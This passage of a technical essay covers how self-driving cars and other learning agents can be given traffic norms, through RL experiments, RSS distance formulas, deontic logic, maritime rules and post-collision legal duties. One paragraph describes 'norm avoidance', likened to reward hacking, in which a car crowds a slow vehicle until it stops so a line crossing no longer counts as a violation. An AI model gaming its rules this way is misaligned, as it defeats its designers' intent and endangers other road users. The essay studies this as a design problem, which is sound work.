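| PPO without norms | 3.39 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| PPO with norms | 0.0032 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

Missed pauses fell partly because the agents ate fewer ghosts and so had fewer occasions to pause. But the agents also learned to pause after eating one. Without norms, they failed to pause after about 93% of the ghosts they ate. With norms, PPO failed after 0.3% and DQN never did. PPO was better at following the top-ranked norm, which it broke in 3% of games, compared with 12% for DQN.

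The score fell by 43% with DQN and 31% with PPO, almost entirely because of the ban on eating ghosts. DQN ate 2.85 fewer ghosts per game, which accounts for 570 of the 634 points it lost. PPO lost 509 points from eating fewer ghosts, but its total score fell by only 469 because it won more games. The pause itself takes one turn, which lowers the score by 1 point. A duty that lowers the score so little is easy to teach, but a duty to drop back behind a slow lorry would conflict much more with the agent's task.

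### The car that stays in the garage

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler also argue against the strict ranking that ordered bolts enforce. If a car's top-ranked norm is to avoid collisions, a strict ranking keeps it in the garage forever, because any trip carries some risk of a collision and staying parked carries none. The merchant that circled near its home showed the same behaviour on a small scale.

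They therefore judge policies by a weaker ordering. A policy's rating is its average score as a share of the maximum, plus a term for each norm. Each term is the share of possible violations of that norm the policy avoids, multiplied by a constant b raised to the power of the norm's rank, with higher powers for more important norms. If b is large enough, the result matches a strict ranking. They chose b = 10. In one set of tests, raising b only marginally reduced violations of the top norm and greatly increased violations of the norm below it.

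The garage argument is sound, but a value of b that suits a game can be far too low for a road. Suppose a car's only norm is not to collide, the probability of a collision on each trip is p, and a completed trip scores 1 while staying at home scores 0. Driving then rates 1 + b(1 − p) and staying rates b, so the car drives whenever p is less than 1/b. With b = 10, it would set out at a 9% risk of collision. To keep the risk below one in a million, b would have to be at least a million. Under the weaker ordering, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that decision should not come from a search for good game scores.

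Other researchers discourage excessive caution directly. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a simulated car a moderate reward for correct stops, such as those at red lights, and an equal penalty for unnecessary ones. The designer must decide when a stop behind a van becomes unnecessary. Rewarding correct stops also brings back a version of the merchant's problem, because a car could gain points by choosing a route with more red lights.

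*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) ranks five objectives for a car crossing junctions in the CARLA driving simulator: safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. If that order were applied strictly, with no exception for lawful passing, the car would wait behind a van blocking its lane, because lane keeping ranks above progress. Any strict ranking that puts staying within the line above avoiding obstruction would have the same effect.

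### From a maze to a road

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler leave driving to future work. The closest road experiment is in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to teach a driving model three rules from the UK Highway Code. Violations fell substantially for yielding and speed limits but only modestly for keeping a safe distance, which requires continuous control and depends on what other vehicles do. Returning to a lane through oncoming traffic also requires continuous control and depends on other vehicles, but unlike the three rules tested, it is a duty that arises from a violation.

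Pac-Man's duty to stop was much simpler than the car's because stopping was always possible, took a single turn and required no judgement about anyone else. The car in the lapsed pass needs 1.2 s to get back, or 12 decisions at ten per second, so a penalty for missing the deadline comes only after many actions. Pac-Man agents that learned from images of the screen already had trouble with delay. They could learn the ban on eating ghosts, or the duty to eat one in time, but training failed when the two conflicted, which the researchers attribute to the delayed penalty. Therefore, only agents that received ready-made facts about the game learned the pause.

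Those facts were also correct. On a road, perception software has to determine whether the car is over the line and whether the way is clear. If the software makes mistakes during training, the car receives penalties for some lawful passes and none for some unlawful ones.

A learning agent may also exploit the conditions under which a norm applies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what its designer wanted. For example, a car that may cross a solid line only to pass a stationary vehicle could learn to crowd a slow one until it stops. Crossing the line would then not count as a violation, so the bolt would not penalise the manoeuvre unless the designer had written a separate norm against crowding.

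An agent trained well on the primary norm seldom violates it, so it gets little practice at meeting the duties that follow a violation. Both games provided that practice by making a violation hard to avoid, through the merchant's map and through Pac-Man's duty to eat a ghost. A designer training a car in simulation could start some runs with the car already over the line, at different speeds and with different gaps in the oncoming traffic. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* checks a finished policy in a similar way, by forcing the agent into a state that violates the primary norm and then verifying whether the later duty holds from there.

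## Responding when another road user breaks a rule

The merchant and Pac-Man had to make up for their own violations, but a car also has to respond when someone else breaks a rule, for example by cutting in too closely. The resulting duty is still a reparational norm, even though the car did nothing wrong. The trigger for this duty is hard to write because the car can't know what the other driver intends and has to rely on what it can measure.

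### Safe distance in RSS

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of careful driving from Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that no car can always avoid a crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it. They instead aim for a car that never causes a crash and that compensates for reasonable mistakes by others.

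The model's main quantity is the safe distance between a car and the one ahead of it. The formula is the one given earlier for the German following-distance rule, except that it also lets the rear car speed up during its response time:

- d = v_r × ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and must then brake at b or more, while the front car may brake at up to B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

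Suppose the rear car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the front car at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Let ρ be 0.5 s, a 2 m/s², b 4 m/s² and B 8 m/s². These values are only illustrative, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them. The safe distance is then 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 25 = 72 m. It changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 72 m |
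| Response time is 1 s | 92 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 44 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 77 m |
| Front car may stop dead | 97 m |

If another car moves in 50 m ahead of an automated car, it has cut in unsafely if the automated car undertakes to brake at a rate b of 4 m/s², but not if b is 6 m/s². Whether the other driver has broken the rule therefore depends partly on a value that driver can't see, so regulators have a good reason to publish these values.

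### A cut-in, step by step

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The required behaviour, which RSS calls the proper response, depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the lengthwise distance, the rear car must brake. If it was the sideways distance, both cars must stop moving towards each other sideways.

Take the same two cars in neighbouring lanes. The gap between them is far below 72 m, which is harmless while each keeps to its lane. Then the front car drifts towards the automated car's lane:

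1. The sideways distance becomes unsafe. The front car has 0.5 s to start correcting. The automated car is driving straight, so it has nothing to correct and need not brake yet.
2. The front car keeps coming and has now broken the rule. It is 30 m ahead. The automated car must now make an evasive manoeuvre, if a legal one exists.
3. The automated car takes 0.5 s to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s². After 1.25 s of braking it has slowed to 20 m/s and is 24 m behind. At equal speeds of 20 m/s the safe distance is 40 m, so it keeps braking.
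4. After another 0.7 s it is travelling at about 17 m/s and is 25 m behind, which is now a safe distance. The duty ends.

An evasive manoeuvre is legal only if it respects the car's duties to everyone else, so the automated car may not swerve towards a vehicle on its other side. The manoeuvre need only work if the car in front continues its present motion. But if that car brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it has moved in, an automated car braking at 4 m/s² will hit it. Braking at 8 m/s² would require a gap of about 27 m, so the automated car would stop with 3 m to spare. Braking harder than the minimum at first is therefore safer.

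Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every road user responds properly, no collisions occur. Every dangerous situation begins from a safe one, and the proper response keeps the cars apart until the situation is safe again or they have stopped. The same reasoning then applies to the next dangerous situation. If a collision happens, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible under RSS, including an automated car that could have evaded a cut-in but didn't.

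*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) shows how to build such a duty into a vehicle. When the safety condition fails, a backup controller takes over and carries out the proper response. It returns control only when the condition holds "robustly", so that the handover doesn't happen while the vehicle is only barely safe.

RSS gives a questionable answer for the lapsed pass beside the van, because it can make the automated car stop in the oncoming lane. When two cars approach each other in one lane at an unsafe distance, both must brake to a stop, and the one on the wrong side must brake harder. The automated car was travelling at 30 km/h and needed another 10 m to return to its own lane. If it must brake at 8 m/s² after 0.5 s, it stops just short of that lane. If 4 m/s² is enough, it gets back before it stops. So if a regulator chose the higher value to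 protect oncoming traffic, the car would stop in the path of that traffic.

### RSS as a set of obligations

RSS states its rules as equations of motion. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) rewrites several of them as obligations, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) revises and extends that work. Both papers use a logic of agency, which distinguishes what will happen from what an agent brings about.

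In this logic, each moment branches into possible futures, and each future has a value. An action is the set of futures it leaves open. A car "sees to it" that an outcome holds if the outcome holds in every future its action leaves open, whatever other road users do. An action is optimal if no other action is better regardless of what everyone else does. The car ought to see to it that an outcome holds if every optimal action guarantees that outcome.

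The 2020 paper illustrates this with a car behind a slower one. Staying behind has a higher value than overtaking through the opposite lane, so the car ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, staying in the opposite lane leads to a collision, so the logic derives a new obligation to change lanes within two time steps. Someone must assign the values, but the logic derives this duty from them without a separate rule.

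Rules about other people's conduct are easy to mistranslate into logic. An obvious translation of the RSS rule that "right-of-way is given, not taken" forbids a car to proceed unless all the others have given way. But if a car is sliding through a wet junction and can't stop, it can satisfy this norm only if everyone else gives way, so it follows that the car ought to make them do so. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace this norm with two others. A car that has not been given the right of way must not proceed, and road users as a group must give the right of way to someone.

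They also changed their reading of assertive driving. The 2020 version required a car changing lanes not to wait for a perfect gap, while the 2021 version only permitted it to accept an imperfect one. The later version fits mixed traffic better because a cautious car shouldn't be breaking a rule by waiting.

Their analysis leaves out the rule that matters most after a cut-in, which requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. They considered its wording too vague to formalise, but RSS gives it a precise meaning by defining an evasive manoeuvre.

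### How a duty passes to the next moment

Suppose a car ought now to make sure that it is back in its lane at the next moment. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that it will still have a duty to be in its lane when that moment comes if it acts optimally now, but not necessarily otherwise.

The same condition applies to a duty with no fixed time. Suppose a car ought to give way eventually but cannot do so yet. If it acts optimally, it still has that duty at the next moment. If it acts badly, the duty may disappear even though the car can still give way, because the best action from its new position may be something else.

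A car that has just violated an obligation has not acted optimally, so neither guarantee covers it. The 2021 paper has one result for that case. If a car ought either to do one thing now or to do another at the next moment, and it fails to do the first, it must do the second if it still can. This holds only in models where every optimal action at the next moment already brings about the second thing, so the designer has to choose values that make this true.

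The logic also removes duties that can't be fulfilled, so once a rear-end collision is unavoidable, the car no longer has a duty to avoid it. This keeps the planner from pursuing an impossible goal, but it changes what can trigger later duties. Because the duty not to collide lapsed before the impact, the car didn't breach it, and a duty to stop and help has to be triggered by the collision itself.

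### Whether RSS lets a car facilitate an accident

Under RSS, an automated car works out its proper response to each road user separately and follows the strictest limit. It has no duty regarding collisions between other road users. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that a driver can help cause such a collision. For example, a driver who brakes repeatedly may make the car behind do the same, until a third car hits the second.

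They read RSS as allowing an automated car not to refrain from bringing about an accident between two other cars, even when it could avoid doing so. In the logic they use, deliberately not refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so they conclude that RSS allows the car to bring about the accident.

The equivalence is sound, but the proof covers only cars that make an accident certain, while the examples describe cars that make one more likely. Seeing to an accident means choosing an action after which it happens whatever anyone else does. Repeated braking doesn't guarantee a pile-up, because the next driver may have kept enough distance.

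A case in the original RSS paper supports the objection better. One car follows another at a safe distance. The leading car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the follower hits the stationary vehicle. Under RSS, the follower isn't to blame, because it could assume that the leading car was also keeping a safe distance. The leading car broke its duty to keep that distance, but it wasn't in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is "not clear" that anyone can blame it. A third party also played a part in the 2023 Cruise robotaxi crash in San Francisco, where another car hit the pedestrian before the robotaxi did.

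RSS treats cars in pairs for a practical reason. If it also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another. Resolving such conflicts would mean considering all the vehicles together, which would take far more computation and a different proof.

Work on RSS has mostly strengthened other parts of the model. *Vision Zero* (2019), which came out before the deontic critique, says that accidents from wrongful driving decisions would become "rare" if everyone complied, though brake failures and perception mistakes would still cause some. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the equations need correct measurements and proposes a new equation for following distance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that the rules for gaps along a lane prevent collisions,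 but this doesn't settle what a car owes to two others that may hit each other. A designer could keep the pairwise limits as hard constraints and add a lower-ranked rule against manoeuvres likely to put two other vehicles in danger from each other.

### Rule 17 at sea

The international collision regulations for ships, known as the COLREGS, have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. When two power-driven vessels cross, one must give way and the other, the stand-on vessel, has priority. Rule 17 tells the stand-on vessel what to do, and *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) summarises its stages. In the notation used earlier, they are:

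- O(hold course and speed|stand-on)
- P(manoeuvre|stand-on, other vessel evidently not giving way)
- O(manoeuvre|stand-on, other vessel can no longer avoid a collision alone)

A car can usually slow down early without breaking a rule, but a stand-on vessel can't, because the other vessel plans its turn assuming the first will hold its course. The regulations give no numbers for "evidently" or for the last stage. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) notes that the regulations as a whole lack measurable quantities, and it studies only the give-way vessel. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses three rules, all for give-way vessels.

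Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, do cover the stand-on vessel. Two of their temporal-logic rules correspond to Rule 17:

- always(stand-on → no turning until no longer stand-on)
- always(emergency → emergency manoeuvre until the emergency is over)

The emergency rule has the highest priority and the stand-on rule the lowest. The software calculates everywhere the other vessel could be during the next 180 s, given limits on its speed and acceleration. An emergency begins if that region overlaps the path the ship would take by holding its course and speed. The ship then usually steers behind the other vessel. If the other vessel is almost straight ahead, the ship first turns by 90°. If the other vessel is approaching from nearly astern, the ship may speed up instead.

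Three kinds of agent were trained on simulated encounters with one other vessel. The third could choose only actions that the software had checked against the rules. The table shows averages for the test encounters.

| Agent | Reached its goal | Collided | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traffic rules in training | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Reward for following the rules | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
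| Checked actions only | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

In 49 encounters based on ship-tracking data from the US coast, the third agent again had no collisions or violations, and the other two collided in 0.41% of runs. In the simulated encounters, adding the check only after training prevented collisions, but the first two agents then reached their goals less than half the time.

The other vessel kept an almost constant course and speed, so it never gave way. The study is therefore a fair test of a ship facing persistent non-compliance, but it doesn't test the harder case in which the other vessel turns late, just as the stand-on vessel starts its own manoeuvre. The software also skips the permitted stage of Rule 17, moving directly from holding course to an obligatory manoeuvre. Krasowski and Althoff could not formally verify that this manoeuvre minimises risk, because the regulations don't define what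 that means. The regulations also don't specify what a ship should do when it must hold its course for one vessel and turn for another.

### Dutch law on mistakes by pedestrians and cyclists

Dutch liability law gives drivers another reason to plan for other people's violations. Prakken explains that, under Article 185 of the Road Traffic Act, the owner of a motor vehicle is liable for harm to pedestrians and cyclists in an accident unless the owner proves force majeure, an event beyond the driver's control. The owner can be liable even if the driver was not negligent and broke no traffic rule.

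Another person's mistake rarely counts as force majeure. If that person is over 14, the mistake must be so unlikely that nobody could reasonably expect the driver to allow for it. Failing to give way, cycling without lights and suddenly crossing the road are too common to qualify. For children under 14, only recklessness bordering on intent qualifies, such as running out in front of traffic as a game. A mistake can still reduce the damages the owner pays. A technical defect in the vehicle is not a defence, which matters when a car fails to detect someone.

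In one RSS example, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed without allowing for the possibility that the pedestrian steps out. If the pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS, but its owner would probably be liable under Article 185.

Suppose the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, and the car responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s². From 50 km/h it needs 19 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. From 40 km/h it needs 13 m and stops in time. RSS does not require the car to slow to 40 km/h, but there is good reason to design a car for Dutch roads to do so.

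An autonomous vehicle can't slow down for everyone on a pavement. Prakken suggests that a vehicle might generally expect people to follow the rules, with exceptions for likely mistakes. According to the commentary he cites, drivers should take more care near obstacles, pedestrian crossings, cycle paths and bus stops. A designer can set lower speeds for these places on a map. Article 185 doesn't apply between two motor vehicles, but Dutch courts still hold drivers to the standard of a perfect driver.

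### Deciding that the other party will not comply

A car or ship that waits for proof of a violation may have no room left to respond. In the cut-in, the front driver had 0.5 s to start correcting. At a sideways speed of 1 m/s, the front car moves half a metre closer before its driver is in breach under RSS.

Krasowski and Althoff's ship checks whether the other vessel could hit it, not whether that vessel has failed to give way. This is safer than guessing intentions, but the check may trigger action before the other vessel has had its full time to comply. The study allows its own ship 130 s to make its turn when it must give way. If the other vessel is allowed the same time and the encounter begins 420 s before a collision, 290 s remain when that time runs out. If the encounter begins only 300 s before, 170 s remain, and the 180 s emergency check has already triggered action by the stand-on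 ship.

Dutch liability law requires drivers to allow for other road users' common mistakes in advance, so they have less need to detect a violation in time. The disadvantage is that this slows traffic wherever such mistakes are likely, even when nobody makes one.

On the road, the best compromise is to begin with a response that does little harm if the other driver turns out to be complying. While the front car still has time to correct its drift, the automated car can prepare its brakes so that it doesn't need 0.5 s to respond after the breach. If the front car then moves in and brakes at 8 m/s², the automated car, braking equally hard, needs a gap of 14 m instead of 27 m. A stand-on ship has fewer such options because even slowing down breaks its duty to keep its speed.

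The response should also be lawful even if the car has misread the situation. If the car mistakes a proper lane change for a violation, braking gently normally breaks no rule, but swerving over a solid line to avoid the other driver might. The car would then have to correct its own violation.

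## What the law requires after a collision when no one is driving

After a collision, every driver involved has legal duties, whoever caused it. Legislators wrote these duties for a person who can get out of the car, help anyone who is hurt and give a name and address. If the driver's seat is empty, someone else has to do these things, and there may be no one there to give first aid.

### What a human driver has to do

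In California, *Vehicle Code section 20001* requires a driver to stop immediately after an accident that injures or kills someone else. A driver who doesn't stop can be imprisoned (in prison or for up to a year in a county jail), fined $1,000 to $10,000, or both. Under *Vehicle Code section 20003*, the driver must also give the other party and any police officer at the scene their name and address, the vehicle's registration number, the owner's details, and the names and addresses of any injured people in their own vehicle. The driver must give injured people "reasonable assistance", which includes taking them to a hospital or arranging transport. According to the City of Soledad's summary of section 20002, drivers must also stop and identify themselves when a collision damages only property.

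The British rule is section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, *Duty of driver to stop, report accident and give information or documents*. It applies when someone other than the driver is hurt, or when the accident damages another vehicle, certain animals or property beside the road. The driver must stop and give a name and address to anyone with reasonable grounds for asking. A driver who doesn't give these details must report the accident to the police as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 24 hours. Section 170 does not require the driver to help the injured.

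Germany has the longest list of duties. According to Polizei Düsseldorf's *Newsletter VUPO 6* (2022), a person involved in an accident must stop at once, secure the traffic, pull aside if the damage is minor, find out the consequences and help the injured. They must also identify themselves on request and show their licence and registration. Someone alone at the scene must wait until others can establish who they are.

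| Duty | California | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Immediately | Yes | Immediately |
| Secure the scene | Not in sections 20001 or 20003 | Not in section 170 | Yes |
| Help the injured | Reasonable assistance | Not in section 170 | Yes |
| Give identity | To the other party and the police | On reasonable request | On request |
| Notify the police | After a death, if no officer is present | If the driver has not given the required details | If the driver leaves before others can take the details |
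| Remain | Until the other duties are done | Long enough to exchange details | Until others have the details, or for a reasonable time |

### Duties without fault

Suppose the automated car has stopped lawfully behind the delivery van and a cyclist rides into the back of the car. A human driver in its place would have broken no rule but would still owe these duties. Section 170 applies to an accident that occurs "owing to the presence of" a vehicle on a road, which includes a stationary car. In Germany, the duty to remain binds anyone whose conduct may have contributed to the accident, according to Bavaria's justice ministry. California's courts treat the injury accident as the event that triggers the duties. In *People v. Martinez* (2019), an appeal court repeated that section 20001 makes it a crime to leave the scene and that the accident itself is not part of the forbidden conduct.

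In the rule base, the collision itself should therefore trigger the duty to stop. If a designer wrote "do not collide ⊗ stop", the duty would begin only when the software classed the collision as the car's own violation, and the car would drive away from any other collision. A plain conditional, collision ⇒ [O] stop, avoids this. The duty is a reparational norm if someone's violation led to the collision and an ordinary duty otherwise, but the car doesn't have to determine which applies before it stops.

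The driver's knowledge also matters. In *People v. Holford* (Tobriner, 1965), California's Supreme Court reversed a conviction under section 20001, requiring that the driver knew of the injury or knew that the accident was of a kind likely to cause one. A car has only sensor readings, not knowledge in that sense, but a designer can still apply the second part of the test by having the car treat any contact with a person, and any hard impact, as a probable injury. Waiting for proof of injury would be a mistake because cameras can't detect some injuries, such as concussions.

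### Who can do each of these things

Read literally, California's post-collision duties apply to no one in a driverless car, because they fall on the driver, defined as a person who drives or controls the vehicle. However, the state's code defines the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. In a robotaxi, that could be a dispatcher or arguably a passenger who presses the start button, though a passenger is poorly suited to almost all of these duties.

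The car has to stop itself after a collision, since nobody else can react in time. A standard jury instruction published by Justia defines "immediately" to mean as soon as reasonably possible under the circumstances, so a car in the oncoming lane can move out of it before stopping.

**Securing the scene** is only partly possible for a car with no driver. It can switch on its hazard lights, but it can't set out the warning triangle that German drivers must also place. Gib Acht im Verkehr (2020), a brochure for accident victims, recommends placing the triangle at a distance in metres equal to the speed limit in km/h, which is 50 m on a city street and 100 m on a faster road. An unhurt passenger could do this if they knew where to find the triangle. Otherwise the fleet owner's staff must do it, and most of the danger of a second collision may have passed by the time they arrive.

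Helping the injured means finding out what they need and providing it. A remote operator with cameras and a microphone can do the first fairly well and can call an ambulance. The jury instruction requires the driver to make a reasonable effort to see that the injured person gets the necessary help, from the driver or someone else, so a call could satisfy much of this duty. Under the same instruction, the presence of bystanders who could help does not excuse the driver, so an operator can't simply assume that they will.

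**Giving identity** is mostly easy for the company, which knows the registration number, the owner and the insurer. But section 20003 also requires the names of injured occupants, and a robotaxi company knows who booked the trip but perhaps not who else got in. People at the scene also need a way to ask the company for these details. FOX LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (2026) describes a new requirement for two-way voice equipment so that officers can speak to remote operators, and an injured cyclist needs that link at least as much as an officer does.

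**Notifying the police** suits the remote operator, who is unhurt, has a precise location and may have a recording of the crash.

**Remaining** at the scene is the duty a machine should perform best, because it has none of a human driver's usual reasons to flee, such as unpaid fines or being drunk. But a driver's presence matters largely because the driver can answer questions and help, and a parked car does neither if no one is listening remotely.

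### How statutes have moved the duties

A 2017 Texas law requires an automated vehicle, or its human operator if it has one, to comply with the ordinary rules on accidents. Because a vehicle cannot be fined or imprisoned, the law treats the owner of the driving system as its operator when assessing compliance with traffic law. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the state has since added licensing and emergency response plans for driverless fleets.

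Other states treat some or all of the driver's duties as met, or switch them off, under certain conditions:

| State | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Georgia (2017) | The vehicle stays at the scene, and the vehicle or its operator promptly contacts the police and gives the required information |
| North Carolina (2017) | The vehicle or its operator promptly reports the crash and calls for medical help if appropriate; the vehicle stays until the others have its registration and insurance details and, after a reportable crash, until an officer releases it |
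| Florida (2019) | The owner, or someone acting for the owner, promptly reports the crash, or the vehicle is capable of alerting the police |

North Carolina's version is the best of these because it keeps a medical duty. Florida's is the weakest because its exemption covers the section that requires drivers to give information and render aid, and on a literal reading the car qualifies if it is able to alert the police, even if it doesn't alert them. A designer who encoded that text faithfully would write an atom such as canAlertPolice, which is already true of the car before any collision.

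Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes journeys with a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who is in a position to take control, from journeys without one. The user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself but keeps a driver's other responsibilities, so that person can stop at the scene, give a name and report the collision. On a journey without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027. The regulations need to deal with section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, because it places duties on drivers, and with section 172, because a fleet owner whom the police ask who was driving can truthfully answer that nobody was.

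Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, the person who approves a stopped car's unlawful manoeuvres, called the technical supervision, has further duties when the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition. This person must contact the passengers without delay and start any measures needed to secure the traffic. The vehicle's keeper must arrange for compliance with traffic rules that aren't about driving as such, which is broad enough to include most of the duties after an accident. The keeper must also store data about accidents and near misses.

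This covers more than the American statutes do, but it fits awkwardly with the criminal law. The offence of leaving the scene was written for people who were there. A supervisor in a control room 200 km away was never at the scene, so they can't leave it. If they hadn't approved any manoeuvre before the crash, it would also be hard to argue that their conduct contributed to it.

### The duty to get help, written out

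The duty to get help is the most useful duty to write out in all five parts because it involves both the car and the company.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The car has touched a person, or has been in an impact hard enough to make an injury likely |
| Who owes the duty | The operating company, through its remote operator |
| Deadline | Speak to the people at the scene within 10 s and call the emergency services within 30 s |
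| Discharge | Professional help has reached everyone who may be hurt, or each of them has clearly declined it |
| Primary norm | Still in force: the car must not hit anyone again, so it stays still until someone has checked that moving is safe |

The trigger doesn't mention fault, so the norm also applies when a cyclist rides into the back of the car. The two deadlines are one designer's interpretation of words like "promptly" and "immediately". A company that can't meet them has too few remote operators for its fleet.

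The condition that ends the duty needs the most careful definition. If the duty ended when the call connected, the operator could hang up after 30 seconds, and nobody would correct the location if the ambulance went to the wrong end of the street. An unconscious person can't decline help, so the duty to them ends only when a crew arrives.

The call also needs a fallback in case the data link fails in the crash or every operator is busy:

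- e1: contactPerson ⇒ [O] operator_callBy30s ⊗ car_callEmergency
- e2: hardImpact ⇒ [O] operator_callBy30s ⊗ car_callEmergency

If the operator misses the deadline, the car has to place an automated call with its location. The missed deadline stays in the log as a violation, which helps regulators track how often this happens.

### Reports to the federal regulator

Companies also have duties to authorities that do not visit the scene. In the United States, the main duty comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue in April 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 s before the crash until the crash ended.

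A report is due within five calendar days if anyone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle has to be towed away. Less serious crashes go into a report due on the 15th of the following month if property damage is expected to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

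Here is how that works for a company that learns of a crash on Tuesday 1 December 2026:

| Crash | Report due |
|---|---|
| The car knocks a cyclist down, and the cyclist is unhurt | Sunday 6 December |
| The car scrapes a parked van, causing $600 of damage | 15 January |
| Another driver bumps the waiting car, causing $600 of damage | None |
| Another driver bumps the waiting car, causing $1,500 of damage | 15 January |
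| Two other cars collide, allegedly because the automated car braked suddenly, and one needs towing | Sunday 6 December |

The Sunday deadline stands because the order extends only the other deadlines past weekends and holidays. The last row follows from the definition of a crash, which includes crashes that the vehicle is only alleged to have contributed to by steering, braking or accelerating. Like RSS, the federal order gives the car no duty about collisions between other road users, but the company must report such a collision if its car allegedly helped cause it.

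The reporting deadline runs from when the company has notice of a crash, which the order defines broadly. A news story or a customer's complaint is enough, whether or not the company has checked the facts. This trigger is well chosen because a company that could wait until it had verified a crash would control its own deadline. If the company later learns materially different information about a crash in the five-day category, it must file an update by the 15th of the next month. A company that reports late can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, or up to about $836,000 for a single report 30 days late.

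The previous version set a shorter deadline. Companies had one day to report deaths, hospital treatment and crashes involving vulnerable road users, and had to send an update within ten days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, its 2026 case for extending the scheme, explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency's own follow-up often began only several days later. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly after noteworthy crashes. NHTSA expects the longer deadline and its other cuts to reduce the annual burden from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

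One of those cuts changed who must report. Manufacturers, software developers and operators used to file separate reports on the same crash. Now each must either report or make sure that another responsible company has, and a second company must file only if it has materially different information. This removes duplicate reports, which NHTSA found confusing. As with "return and report", each company might assume that another has reported, but a company that relies on another to file remains responsible if the other doesn't.

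California has aligned its collision reports with the federal order. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) also requires regular reports on matters such as system failures and immobilised vehicles. Monthly reports began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly report was due by 30 September.

### California's notices of noncompliance

The federal order applies only after a crash, so it doesn't cover an illegal turn that hits nobody. Police also had trouble dealing with such turns. Land Line's *Driverless vehicle dodges ticket* (2025) reports that a driverless car in San Bruno, California, avoided a ticket for one. According to the California State Assembly, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a company's permit at the time, a penalty far too severe for one illegal turn.

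Assembly Bill 1777, which the California Legislature passed in 2024, created a less severe enforcement measure. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an apparent moving violation can issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the manufacturer. The notice must identify the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate.

Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer issuing a notice of noncompliance may tell the remote operator that it is coming. The officer then leaves it in the vehicle where the registration papers are kept or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the notice goes to the company's address. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer judged the driving dangerous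 and marked the notice for priority review.

If an officer puts a notice in an empty car late on a Friday, it is unclear when the company receives it. That might be when the officer leaves the notice, or only when somebody opens the compartment at the depot. The bill counted the 72 hours from issuance but let the DMV choose another timeframe. A careful company would count from when the officer speaks to the remote operator, or from when the car detects that someone has opened the compartment.

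The DMV's memo attaches no fine or penalty points to the violation, so FOX LA goes too far in describing the notices as mirroring the consequences that human drivers face. The memo does allow the department to restrict, suspend or revoke a permit if the manufacturer fails to forward a notice on time. The notices mainly supply evidence that the DMV can use in permit decisions. Permit decisions can be severe. In November 2026 the department banned Waymo's vehicles from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

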